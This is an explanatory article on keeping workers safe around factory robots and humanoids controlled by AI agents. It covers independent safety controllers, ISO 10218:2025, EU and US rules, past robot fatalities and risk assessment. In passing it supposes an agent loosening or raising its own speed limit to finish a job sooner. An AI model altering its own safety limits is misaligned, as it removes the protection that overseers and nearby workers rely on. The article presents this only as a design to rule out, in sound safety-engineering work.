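# Keeping people safe around factory robots and humanoids controlled by AI agents

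## The robot, the AI agent and the safety controller

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, most often a jointed arm on a fixed base, that moves tools or workpieces in a factory. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, dates the first one in a car plant to 1961, when it pulled parts out of a die-casting machine. For decades such arms repeated fixed motions inside cages, and factories protected people mainly by keeping them out. Some robots now work beside people without a fence, and AI agents have begun to replace the fixed program. An AI agent, in this sense, is a learned system that chooses a robot's tasks or motions at run time. Agents control both arms and humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human body. Nobody can know in advance every motion an agent will choose, so the safety of people nearby depends on the safety controller,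 a part of the machine that the agent cannot control.

### From an instruction to a movement

In an example work cell, a robot arm fetches metal gearbox housings from a rack and hands them to an assembler at a bench, with no fence between the arm and the assembler. Someone gives the instruction "bring the next housing to the assembler".

The agent receives that sentence together with camera images of the cell. In one common design, it outputs a task, such as picking up the housing in the fourth slot and carrying it to the bench. Ordinary software called a motion planner then computes a path from rack to bench that avoids the obstacles in its map, and assigns a time to every point on the path. In the other design, the agent is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion commands. A VLA does much of the planner's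 work itself, producing a short series of target positions that it updates as new images arrive.

Either way, the targets go to the joint controller. It compares the measured angle of each joint with the angle the path requires hundreds of times a second or more, and adjusts the current to the motors that turn the joints to reduce any difference. Brakes hold the arm in place when the power is off.

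In real systems, these layers are slightly less distinct. Helix, which the Californian humanoid maker Figure introduced in February 2025, splits the agent into a larger model that interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a small, fast network that issues movement commands for the upper body 200 times a second. The order of events and the weakness are still the same, though. The joint controller will follow a path through the assembler's head as accurately as any other path. The planner avoids only the obstacles on its map, and a VLA avoids people only as far as it has been trained to.

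### The controller beside the chain

The safety controller takes no commands from this chain. It may be a separate computer or a separately assessed part of the robot's control cabinet. It independently reads the joints' positions and speeds, usually over two channels that check each other. It also reads devices such as emergency-stop buttons and laser scanners that monitor the floor. It compares these readings with limits set by the integrator, the party that combines the robot, tool and surroundings into a working application and is responsible for its safety. If a reading passes a limit, the safety controller brakes the arm or cuts the power to its motors.

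If the agent misreads an image and commands a swing towards the bench at twice the permitted speed, the planner and the joint controller pass the command along. The safety controller does not receive the command. It measures the arm's speed and stops the arm because it is moving too fast.

The arrangement fails if the agent, or anyone else on the network, can rewrite the limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, and finds new rules on this point. The 2025 edition adds a section on setting the parameters of safety functions, with checksums and identifiers to verify the settings. Another new section calls for a cyber threat assessment and, where a threat could create a safety risk, for measures such as user authentication.

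A safety controller of this kind is crude. It works from joint angles, speeds and a signal that something has entered a zone, so it cannot recognise a housing or predict what the assembler is about to do. This makes it practical to test but also causes many unnecessary stops. Humanoid makers and their suppliers want safety systems that take more into account. John Keilman, in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, describes a new Nvidia safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot in unsafe conditions and otherwise lets it carry on. Amit Goel, who works on robotics at Nvidia, told him that the safety side and the working side of the robot need to exchange information often. The safety side can receive more sensor data and stay independent, but letting the agent's own judgement loosen a limit would defeat the purpose of that independence.

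### What an agent changes

A robot running a fixed program repeats the same cycle every time, so the integrator can run the whole cycle slowly, watch every path, find the point where the arm moves fastest or comes closest to the bench, and measure how long the arm takes to stop there. Keilman, using the industry's terms, calls traditional robots "deterministic" and AI-driven humanoids "probabilistic".

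Nobody can list and approve every motion of an AI-controlled robot beforehand, and randomness is the smaller part of the reason. A neural network with fixed weights and no random sampling gives the same output for the same input every time, but the input never quite repeats. "Bring the next housing" and "grab her another housing" are different inputs, and either might lead to a different grip or route. So might low sun through a skylight or a jacket over the back of a chair. A model update changes the weights themselves, so the paths that the integrator watched last month are no longer evidence of what the arm will do. Most of these changes in input or weights will do no harm.

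Makers are selling that same flexibility. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, a VLA from March 2025, controls two-armed tabletop robots, and an adapted version controls Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. Factories have been careful with such machines so far. Robots from the Oregon company Agility work in an auto-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint, much as a welding arm would have done forty years ago.

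### Safety functions and how reliable they must be

If the integrator cannot approve each motion, it can limit the robot's motions instead. The safety envelope is the set of positions, speeds, separations and contact forces that the robot must stay within, and something other than the agent enforces it. In the housing cell, the envelope might require the robot to stay over the rack, the bench and the strip between them, slow down when someone stands at the bench, and never press on a person harder than a set force.

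Safety functions enforce the envelope. A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. A monitored speed limit is one, because without it the arm may be moving too fast for the assembler to dodge. The camera that finds the next housing doesn't qualify, since its failure would waste a housing rather than injure someone. Hartmann and colleagues list several safety functions that the 2025 edition adds or spells out, including limits on stopping time and stopping distance, and an interlock that keeps the robot from restarting by itself.

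Equipment is safety-rated if it has been designed and assessed to a stated grade of reliability. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, gives each safety function a performance level (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. Both scales are based on PFHD, the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would stop the function from working when needed.

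| PL | PFHD (per hour) | Corresponding SIL | Average time to a dangerous failure at the worst permitted value, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | about 1 year |
| b | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | about 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | 1 | about 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | about 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | about 1,140 years |

A circuit's PL depends on its structure, its self-tests and how its makers developed the software, as well as on its PFHD. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d or SIL 2 for every robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition keeps that requirement for Class II robots but allows PL b or SIL 1 for Class I, which covers robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 N and a speed of up to 250 mm per second. An arm that lifts gearbox housings at a useful pace will almost certainly fall into Class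 II.

The figure of 114 years is an average for one safety function on one machine. A thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, with a speed monitor at the least reliable end of PL d, would have about four dangerous failures a year in total. Each failure would injure someone only if the arm then moved too fast with a person in reach. PFHD also covers only failures of the safety equipment, such as a relay whose contacts have welded shut. It doesn't measure how often the agent picks a bad motion.

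When a safety function finds a limit broken, it triggers a protective stop. If the assembler leans past the line that the scanner watches and the arm halts, that is a protective stop; if she hits the red button, it is an emergency stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping, which it calls stop categories. A protective stop can use any of them, but an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that the power always ends up off:

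- Category 0 cuts the power at once. If the two channels disagree about where the elbow joint is, the safety controller can no longer trust its own readings, so it drops the power and lets the brakes clamp. The arm may stray from its path as it stops.
- Category 1 brakes first and cuts the power afterwards. When a technician opens a gate, the arm slows to rest along its planned path and then loses power.
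- Category 2 brakes and leaves the power on. When the assembler reaches for a housing in the gripper, the arm halts and holds it while the safety controller monitors the standstill, ready to cut the power if the arm creeps.

A fixed arm with good brakes is safe without power. A humanoid without power falls over, which is why it needs separate treatment.

ISO 10218:2025 calls an application collaborative if people and a moving robot may share space. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" (or "cobot", as the trade says), because the same arm may be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a knife. Three techniques are common in collaborative applications. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) uses a calculated minimum distance to slow or stop the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps its force and pressure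 below limits for each part of the body. In hand-guided control, a person moves the robot by holding it or a handle on it.

### How robots have injured people

A robot arm can strike someone and move on, leaving the body part free to recoil. It can also clamp a person against something solid, which is often worse because the force does not let up. In 1984, a die-casting system operator in Michigan, who had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, went inside the safety rail. He was there to clear scrap metal from the floor, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*. CDC, the US public health agency, reported that he was pinned between the back of the robot and a four-inch-thick steel pole meant to limit the arm's travel. The robot stalled but kept pressing against his chest. His heart stopped and he died five days later, although the medical examiner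 saw no physical signs of crushing.

A tool such as a welding torch or a blade can do harm that the arm alone would not. A gripper that loses its hold can drop a housing on a foot. A robot that seems to be off can also start. Layne describes two workers who were killed when machines started moving. One was standing on top of an injection-moulding machine's robot, looking for tools, when the machine cycled automatically. The other was pulling debris out of a laser-guided forklift when it restarted. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* reports that in the late 1980s a Japanese official counted ten deaths in nine years and attributed six to unexpected robot movements.

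Robert Williams was the first person known to have been killed by a robot. He was 25 and worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a five-storey automated storage system moved castings on one-ton carts with mechanical arms. On 25 January 1979 the system gave wrong stock readings, and the plant sent Williams up to fetch parts by hand. (Judge Sullivan wrote in the court opinion that it happened on 26 January and that Williams was looking into a malfunction.) On the third level, the arm of a cart that was still running hit him from behind and killed him. The machine kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million. Hackaday reports that the plant had a tagging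 procedure for people who entered the area, but nobody had taught it to Williams.

Kenji Urada, 37, was a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. On 4 July 1981 he went to check a faulty robot. Opening the fence around it would have cut its power, but he climbed over, apparently started the robot by accident, and its arm pinned him against the next machine. His colleagues did not know the controls well enough to stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns* later reported that the International Labor Organization blamed most robot mishaps on human error and cited a Japanese death from that year which matches Urada's. That blame seems only half fair in his case, because the fence's interlock could detect whether the fence was open but not whether someone had climbed over it.

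Later records look much like these two cases. Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for 1992 to 2017 and found 41 robot-related deaths. Thirty-four involved stationary robots, and in 32 the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. The census classified 25 as people caught in running machinery. At least 24 happened during maintenance, and where the record named the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in Japan, where accidents most often happened after someone entered the robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. The typical victim's job therefore took them inside the guard, where a fence gives little protection unless the power is off and locked off. Such deaths have continued,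 and the *Accident Search Results* of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, include one from February 2024, when a robot arm crushed a worker.

Nonfatal injuries are more varied. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85% of them for medical care or at most a week off work. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58%, but strains made up another fifth and falls a tenth, so many of the claims had little to do with a moving robot arm. Temporary factory workers appear often in the claims. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers severe cases, using reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022 that described 77 robot accidents. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while those with mobile robots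 mainly caused broken legs and feet.

All these counts are rough. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched short narratives for keywords and thinks he missed some deaths. In Ohio, claims fell by half over the twenty years, but Suresh and colleagues had no reliable employee counts, so they could not calculate a rate. Their classification of three quarters of the claims as collaborative deserves some suspicion, because reviewers judged this from narratives of one to three sentences and the series starts in 2001, well before collaborative arms were common in factories. Many of those workers were probably just loading parts near an ordinary robot.

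The records contain almost nothing about robots controlled by AI agents. They stop in 2017, 2020 and 2022, and most of Layne's cases appear to involve traditional machines. Humanoid makers told Keilman they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by one of their robots, though he mentions one that kicked a small child during a performance in China. The makers' answer is encouraging, but they have an interest in giving it, and it covers a small number of machines, some of them in cages. Without a figure for the hours people have spent within reach of these machines, nobody can calculate their risk and compare it with that of an ordinary robot arm.

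## Finding out which standards and laws apply

The integrator of the housing cell has to decide, within the limits set by standards and laws, how fast the arm may move, how close it may come to the assembler and how hard it may press. A standard is a technical agreement that a company can choose whether to follow, while a law is mandatory. Standards can still have legal effects. A maker in the EU who follows an officially listed standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and a US inspector can use a standard as evidence that an employer should have known about a danger.

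The quickest way to find the right standard is to ask whether the robot stays upright when it loses power. An arm bolted to the floor does, and ISO 10218 covers it. An arm on a stable wheeled platform also stays upright, but ISO 10218 covers only the arm, and other standards cover the driving. A robot that has to balance falls over, and ISO has no finished safety standard for such robots in factories. Which law applies then depends on the market where the robot is sold, and an altered machine may legally count as a new one.

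### Who answers for what under ISO 10218

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1, for robot manufacturers, treats the arm as partly completed machinery because nobody can judge whether it is safe until it has a tool and a job. Part 2, for integrators, covers the whole application. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, that includes the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machines, whereas the 2011 edition dealt mainly with the robot, its tool and its peripherals.

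An AI agent replaces much of the task program, so the integrator presumably has to assess it as part of the application. The standard gives little guidance on this. The contents list of the British edition of Part 1, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has headings for packaging and lasers but none for machine learning.

The manufacturer must verify and validate the robot's design. Its handbook must state the performance level, failure probability and response time of each safety function, which the integrator needs to calculate how far the arm travels before it stops.

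The integrator must assess the risks of the application under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk. Part 2 now lists 22 tasks to consider, up from ten, including changing the application, integrating software and disposing of the cell. If the cell relies on power and force limiting, the integrator must also measure contact forces and pressures. The user's handbook for the finished cell must list the integrator's assumptions, such as the number of people near the robot and its stopping distance.

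The user is the company that runs the cell, and the operator is the person who works in it. In the housing cell, the factory is the user and the assembler is the operator. The factory has to train her, maintain the equipment and carry out the security measures in the handbook. If its own engineers buy an arm and build the cell, the factory is also the integrator.

### An application can be collaborative, an arm cannot

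Dropping the term "collaborative robot" also changes what a robot seller can claim. A manufacturer can supply an arm with speed monitoring and force limiting, but according to BSI, only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. An inspector can therefore learn almost nothing about the cell where the robot is installed from the word "cobot" in a sales brochure.

Integrators used to find the detailed rules for such cells in ISO/TS 15066, a separate technical specification from 2016. Hartmann and colleagues write that Part 2 has fully absorbed it, but according to the introduction to Part 1, only most of its requirements went into Part 2. An integrator with an older cell designed to the specification should therefore compare it with Part 2 to see whether any requirements were left out.

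### Class I and Class II robots

A robot that stays within all three limits on moving mass, force and speed is Class I and needs only PL b instead of PL d. Part 1 includes a test for measuring maximum force.

Those limits rule out most useful factory arms. The force limit of 50 N is about the weight of a 5 kg object, and at the speed limit of 250 mm per second an arm takes six seconds to carry a housing 1.5 metres. The lower grade is a significant concession, because a function that just meets PL b may fail dangerously ten times as often as one that just meets PL d.

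The rule that Class II means PL d does not hold for every safety function in a finished cell. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Part 2 gives each safety function its own default. The default is PL d for a protective stop and for limiting the arm to a reduced speed of 250 mm per second or less. It is only PL c for an emergency stop, presumably because that stop works only after someone notices the danger and presses a button.

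An integrator can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork. That effort would be hard to justify for the housing cell, because the cell depends on its protective stops and PL d equipment is common.

### Which annexes are binding

Much of the practical detail in ISO 10218 is in its annexes. Normative annexes are binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, while informative annexes are guidance. Parts 1 and 2 of the standard use the same annex letters for different subjects, so it is easy to quote the wrong rule.

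| Annex | Part 1: the robot | Part 2: the application |
|---|---|---|
| C | Safety functions: binding | Safety functions and their default performance levels: sources disagree |
| H | Measuring stopping time and distance: binding | Methods of verification and validation: guidance |
| L | No such annex | Calculating the protective separation distance: binding |
| M | No such annex | Force and pressure limits for parts of the body: guidance |
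| N | No such annex | Measuring contact forces and pressures: guidance |

BSI's contents list confirms the entries for Part 1. The entries for Part 2 come from Hartmann and colleagues, and sources disagree about one of them. Hartmann and colleagues describe Annex C as normative, while Umbreit refers to an informative annex of safety functions. The disagreement doesn't affect integrators who keep to the default performance levels, but an integrator who wants to use a lower level should check the standard itself.

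Annex M is guidance, but the main text of Part 2 requires the integrator to check contact against biomechanical limits and refers to the annex for the figures. The integrator could use other limits, but would then have to defend them, probably to an insurer or a court after an injury.

Annex H of Part 1 is binding, but manufacturers must follow its measurement requirements only for robots without safety functions that limit stopping time or distance. For those robots, they must supply data at 33, 66 and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach.

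### Network security

Both parts include the new duty to assess cyber threats, so it applies to the manufacturer and the integrator. A manufacturer might find that anyone on the network can open the arm's settings page without a password. The integrator examines different connections, such as the link between the agent's computer and the cell, or a maintenance login that the agent's supplier uses from another country.

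The measures in Part 1 against threats to safety include user authentication and encrypted communication. The integrator must also tell the user which protections the cell has, such as firewalls and recovery plans, and what the user must keep up to date. These duties matter more when the agent gets regular updates, because each update requires access to the cell. Leaving the supplier's login open weakens the safety envelope, even if the factory follows every safety rule.

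### Arms on mobile bases

Suppose the factory puts the housing arm on a wheeled platform so that it can serve two benches. The arm still counts as an industrial robot, so ISO 10218 applies if the arm hits the assembler, but the standard has no rules for the platform running over her foot. The web page for Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists mobility among the hazards the standard does not cover, both for mobile platforms and for driverless trucks. Hartmann and colleagues describe mobile platforms as excluded in one place and as an extension of the scope in another, and both descriptions are partly right.

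If the platform is a driverless industrial truck, ISO 3691-4 applies to it. ISO is developing another standard, ISO/WD 26058-1 (project number 92460), for most other industrial mobile robots. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* lists it as a working draft whose comment period had closed by June 2026. A second part, on integration, is to follow.

The integrator still has to address the risks of combining the arm and the platform. An arm that is safe on a fixed base may reach a person's head when the platform turns with the arm stretched out, and a heavy housing at full reach may tip the platform. Teams that assess the arm and the platform separately will miss both problems.

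### Balancing robots

The existing standards do not fully cover humanoids and other balancing robots. According to BSI's page for the original project proposal, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial environments.

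A humanoid's arms may still fall under ISO 10218. In the comments on The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), one reader asked whether his humanoid could ever count as an industrial robot. Another quoted the definition, which includes programmable manipulators fixed to a mobile platform, and concluded that it could, apart from its mobility. This is one reader's interpretation, and it depends on treating legs as a platform. Even if it is wrong, it is sensible to apply the standard's rules for grippers, contact and safety functions to a humanoid's upper body.

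The missing standard is ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a US trade association, told ZDNet Korea that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. The committee therefore grouped the robots by whether they can fall when they lose power. The standard will cover a headless machine balancing on two wheels, but not a robot with a head and two arms on a stable four-wheeled base.

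ISO listed *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft under review in June 2026. At that stage, committee members comment on the text, which must still go through a wider enquiry and final approval. The draft excludes robots whose travel speed and direction are controlled solely by a person, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone drives by remote control at all times.

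ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, and Franklin gives May 2028 as the target for publication. She calls the schedule fast, and it is less than half as long as the revision of ISO 10218, which took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Even if the committee meets its target, Part 1 will cover only the robot. ISO plans a separate second part on integration, so a factory could have a humanoid built to a published standard but no dedicated standard for the cell around it.

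Until then, makers and integrators have to start from a risk assessment under ISO 12100 and borrow what fits from the existing standards. They can also design to the draft, as long as they expect it to change. Franklin advises planning the safety architecture and the certification together from the start. This seems right especially for humanoids, since it would be difficult to add a safe way of falling after the machine is finished.

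An ISO standard is not automatically binding in China, Korea or any other country. National bodies can adopt it, write separate standards, or do both. Korea hosted the third meeting on ISO 25785-1, in Seoul, and ISO's robotics committee has recently formed another working group, this one on datasets for humanoids. Taking part in an ISO project does not oblige a country to adopt the result, so a company selling in several markets still has to check the national rules in each one.

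### Machinery law in the European Union

EU law covers all three kinds of robot, whether or not a suitable standard exists. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, on 20 January 2027. Both set essential health and safety requirements. The maker of a complete machine must show that the machine meets them, issue a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. The integrator normally counts as the maker of the housing cell, because the arm arrives as partly completed machinery with instructions for building it into the cell.

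Harmonised standards make it easier to show that a machine meets EU law. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a machine follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A maker who does something else has to show that the alternative is safe enough.

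BSI's edition of Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 shows that CEN, the European standards committee, approved the text in January 2025 and gave its 34 national members until September to adopt it. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the standard as a global document without mandatory European endorsement. IBF Solutions reports that a lawsuit by ISO and IEC, which followed a ruling by the European Court of Justice, delayed the standard's legal citation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited both parts on 7 September 2026.

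The same decision repeals the list of standards under the Directive from 20 January 2027, so the citation gives a presumption of conformity under the Directive for only about four and a half months. The Regulation also provides a presumption of conformity, but only for standards cited under the Regulation. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) was still discussing a gap analysis of the standards that it might cite again. An integrator who expects to hand over a cell in February 2027 should therefore check the list under the Regulation. If ISO 10218 is not on it, the standard is still a good technical guide, but following it no longer gives the legal presumption.

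The citation also has gaps. A table in BSI's edition matches the clauses of Part 1 to the Directive's requirements and marks the section on mobility "Not covered", so someone who puts an arm on a moving platform cannot use Part 1 to claim conformity for the driving.

### Learned safety functions and changed machines

The Regulation sets stricter rules for machine learning that performs a safety function. Annex I, Part A, lists safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products, must examine the safety component or built-in system, because the maker's own assessment is not enough.

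In the housing cell, the agent chooses the path, but a laser scanner and an ordinary safety controller stop the arm. The learned part does not ensure the safety function, so this rule does not require a notified body. It would require one if the integrator replaced the scanner with a camera whose neural network recognises people and triggers the slowdown. It would also require one for a humanoid safety system of the kind Nvidia is developing, if a learned model decides when to stop the robot.

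It is unclear whether the Regulation's provisions on evolving behaviour cover a neural network whose weights are frozen after training. A maker could argue that they don't, because the network's behaviour does not evolve once the machine is in service. But the Regulation refers to machine-learning approaches, and the danger of missing a person in an unfamiliar jacket is much the same either way. A maker planning to use such a network to protect people should ask a notified body before building the machine.

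Annex III of the Regulation is close to the principle behind the safety envelope. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A design that lets an agent raise its own speed limit to finish a job sooner would be very hard to defend under these rules.

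Under the Regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, made after the machine is on the market or in service. The change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

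If a factory takes a fenced arm that runs a fixed program, removes the fence, installs an AI agent and connects a new laser scanner to the safety controller, it has very likely made a substantial modification. It would then have to assess the cell again and issue its own declaration. A later update to the agent is probably not a substantial modification if it leaves the safety functions and their limits unchanged. The update's effects still need testing, because it can introduce a new hazard, such as a grip that drops housings, even when the arm stays within its limits.

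The EU's AI Act may add duties. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a machine and the machine needs an outside conformity assessment. Safety components include parts whose malfunction endangers people, which could describe an agent that swings heavy housings. If the housing cell doesn't need an outside assessment, however, it would not meet the second condition. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, so a maker has to check the amended text and its dates before relying on this reasoning.

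### Standards and inspectors in the United States

The US has adopted ISO 10218 as a national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *New U.S. Standard Sets Benchmark for Industrial Robot Safety* reported in September 2025 that A3 had released the revised version, with a third part for users of robot cells planned for later that year. Canada has also adopted ISO 10218, as CSA Z434, according to The Robot Report.

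R15.06 is voluntary, and OSHA has no regulation specific to robots. Its inspectors apply general rules, such as those on guarding machines and locking off the power during maintenance. They can also use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

To prove a case under that clause, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A published standard helps show both. If the housing arm broke the assembler's wrist in a cell without separation monitoring or force limits, an inspector could use R15.06 as evidence that the industry knew about the danger and had workable remedies. The employer could answer that another method protected her equally well, but it would need evidence.

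OSHA places duties on the employer, which is usually the user of the robot cell. EU machinery law applies earlier, to whoever supplies the machine or puts it into service. US manufacturers and integrators still have reasons to follow R15.06, since customers can require it in a contract and injured workers or their families can sue, as Robert Williams's family did. R15.06 offers less guidance on humanoids because it follows ISO 10218 and has the same gap on mobility, but the employer's general duty still applies.

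### Rules by robot type and market

| Robot | Market | Rule | Status | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | International | ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Published in February 2025; voluntary | Manufacturer for Part 1, integrator for Part 2 |
| Fixed arm | EU, until 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive, with EN ISO 10218:2025 | In force; standard cited since 7 September 2026 | Manufacturer and integrator |
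| Any robot | EU, from 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Replaces the Directive; standards need a new citation | Manufacturer, integrator and anyone who substantially modifies a machine |
| Any robot with a self-evolving learned safety function | EU, from 20 January 2027 | Annex I, Part A, of the Machinery Regulation | Outside assessment required | Manufacturer or integrator, with a notified body |
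| Fixed arm | US | ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Released in 2025; voluntary | Manufacturer and integrator |
| Any robot | US | OSHA's general rules and general duty clause | In force | Employer |
| Arm on a mobile base | International | ISO 10218 for the arm; ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks; ISO 26058-1 for most other mobile robots | ISO 26058-1 was a working draft in June 2026 | Manufacturers of arm and base; integrator for the combination |
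| Balancing robot | International | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026; target May 2028 | Manufacturer; integrator relies on ISO 12100 for now |
| Balancing robot | EU | Machinery law, with a planned European version of ISO 25785-1 | Law applies now; standard unfinished | Manufacturer and integrator |

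## Assessing the risks and keeping the agent out of the safety functions

ISO 12100 sets out one procedure for all machinery. The integrator states the limits of the machine, looks for hazards in every task, estimates the risk from each hazard and reduces the risks that are too high. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had its own instructions for doing this with robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition replaces them with a requirement to follow ISO 12100. ISO 12100 dates from 2010, when a designer could normally describe a machine's motions in advance. There is no such description for an arm controlled by an AI agent, so the assessment has to start from what the arm is able to do.

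### The example cell

Calculating safety distances, forces and failure rates requires exact numbers, so from here on the example is a cell with fixed specifications instead of the housing cell. In this cell, a robot arm stands on a bench with no fence around it. An AI agent commands the arm to pick metal castings out of three bins and place them in a tray beside an assembler, who fits them together.

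- The arm can carry 10 kg. The gripper weighs 2 kg and the heaviest casting 5 kg.
- The arm's moving parts weigh 26 kg, which makes it a Class II robot.
- It reaches 1.3 metres and can move the gripper at up to 2 metres per second.
- A laser scanner monitors the floor around the bench. When someone is in the outer zone, the arm slows to 250 mm per second, and when someone enters the inner zone, it stops. The assembler normally stands in the outer zone.

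These numbers are part of the machine's limits. The limits of use cover who works there and with what, in this case one trained assembler and castings of up to 5 kg. The limits of space include the arm's reach plus anything that sticks out of the gripper. The limits of time cover the life of the equipment, and for an agent they should also include the version of the model weights that the integrator assessed.

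Besides the assembler's ordinary work, someone has to refill the bins, retrieve a dropped casting from behind the arm, swap the gripper and install new versions of the agent. Most of the robot deaths that Layne found happened during maintenance, so these tasks deserve as much attention in the risk assessment as production.

### Hazards when nobody knows the motions

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes the chain from hazard to harm that underlies ISO 12100. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy load. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, and it may lead to harm. In the example cell, a 5 kg casting moving at 2 metres per second is always a hazard, and it creates a hazardous situation when the assembler's head is somewhere the casting could go.

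With a fixed program, the integrator knows the robot's path in advance. Suppose it crosses the bench at elbow height, at 0.6 metres per second, and never comes within 40 cm of the assembler. She is exposed only if she leans in, so the integrator can concentrate on that case. With an agent, the integrator has to assume any motion that the hardware and the enforced limits allow. That includes the casting moving towards her at head height and full speed as she bends down for a screw. At that speed, it has about eleven times as much kinetic energy as on the programmed path.

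The integrator can count a limit in the risk assessment only if a mechanical stop or a safety function of the required performance level enforces it. An instruction to the agent to keep away from the assembler or a forbidden area on the motion planner's map doesn't count. The bare arm at 2 metres per second is too dangerous, so the integrator adds the limit of 250 mm per second and repeats the assessment with that speed as the new worst case.

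Besides the robot's motions, the integrator has to assess every object within reach that the gripper can lift, and every place where it could let go. The agent could pick up the assembler's knife, or hold a long casting by one end so that it sticks out 20 cm beyond the arm's normal reach. It could also open the gripper and drop a casting on her foot without breaking any speed limit.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a method for finding the causes of such events. The analyst looks for unsafe actions and traces them to causes such as delayed feedback or an incorrect model. In the cell, the agent might rely on a two-second-old image and place a casting in the tray after the assembler has put her hand there. The survey warns that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model, so it is better not to rely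 on a list of causes. A speed limit works against a bad command whatever caused it. The survey also points out that success at the task does not establish safety. An agent could place every casting correctly for a month while swinging each one close to the assembler's head.

The assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. Familiar examples are hanging a coat in front of the scanner and leaning across the bench. If the agent follows spoken or written instructions, people can also misuse it through what they say or write. An assembler who points and says "Put it here" gives the agent a destination next to their finger. "Quick, the other one" might make the robot reverse direction with a casting in the gripper. An agent that accepts speech may also act on a remark the assembler meant for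 a colleague.

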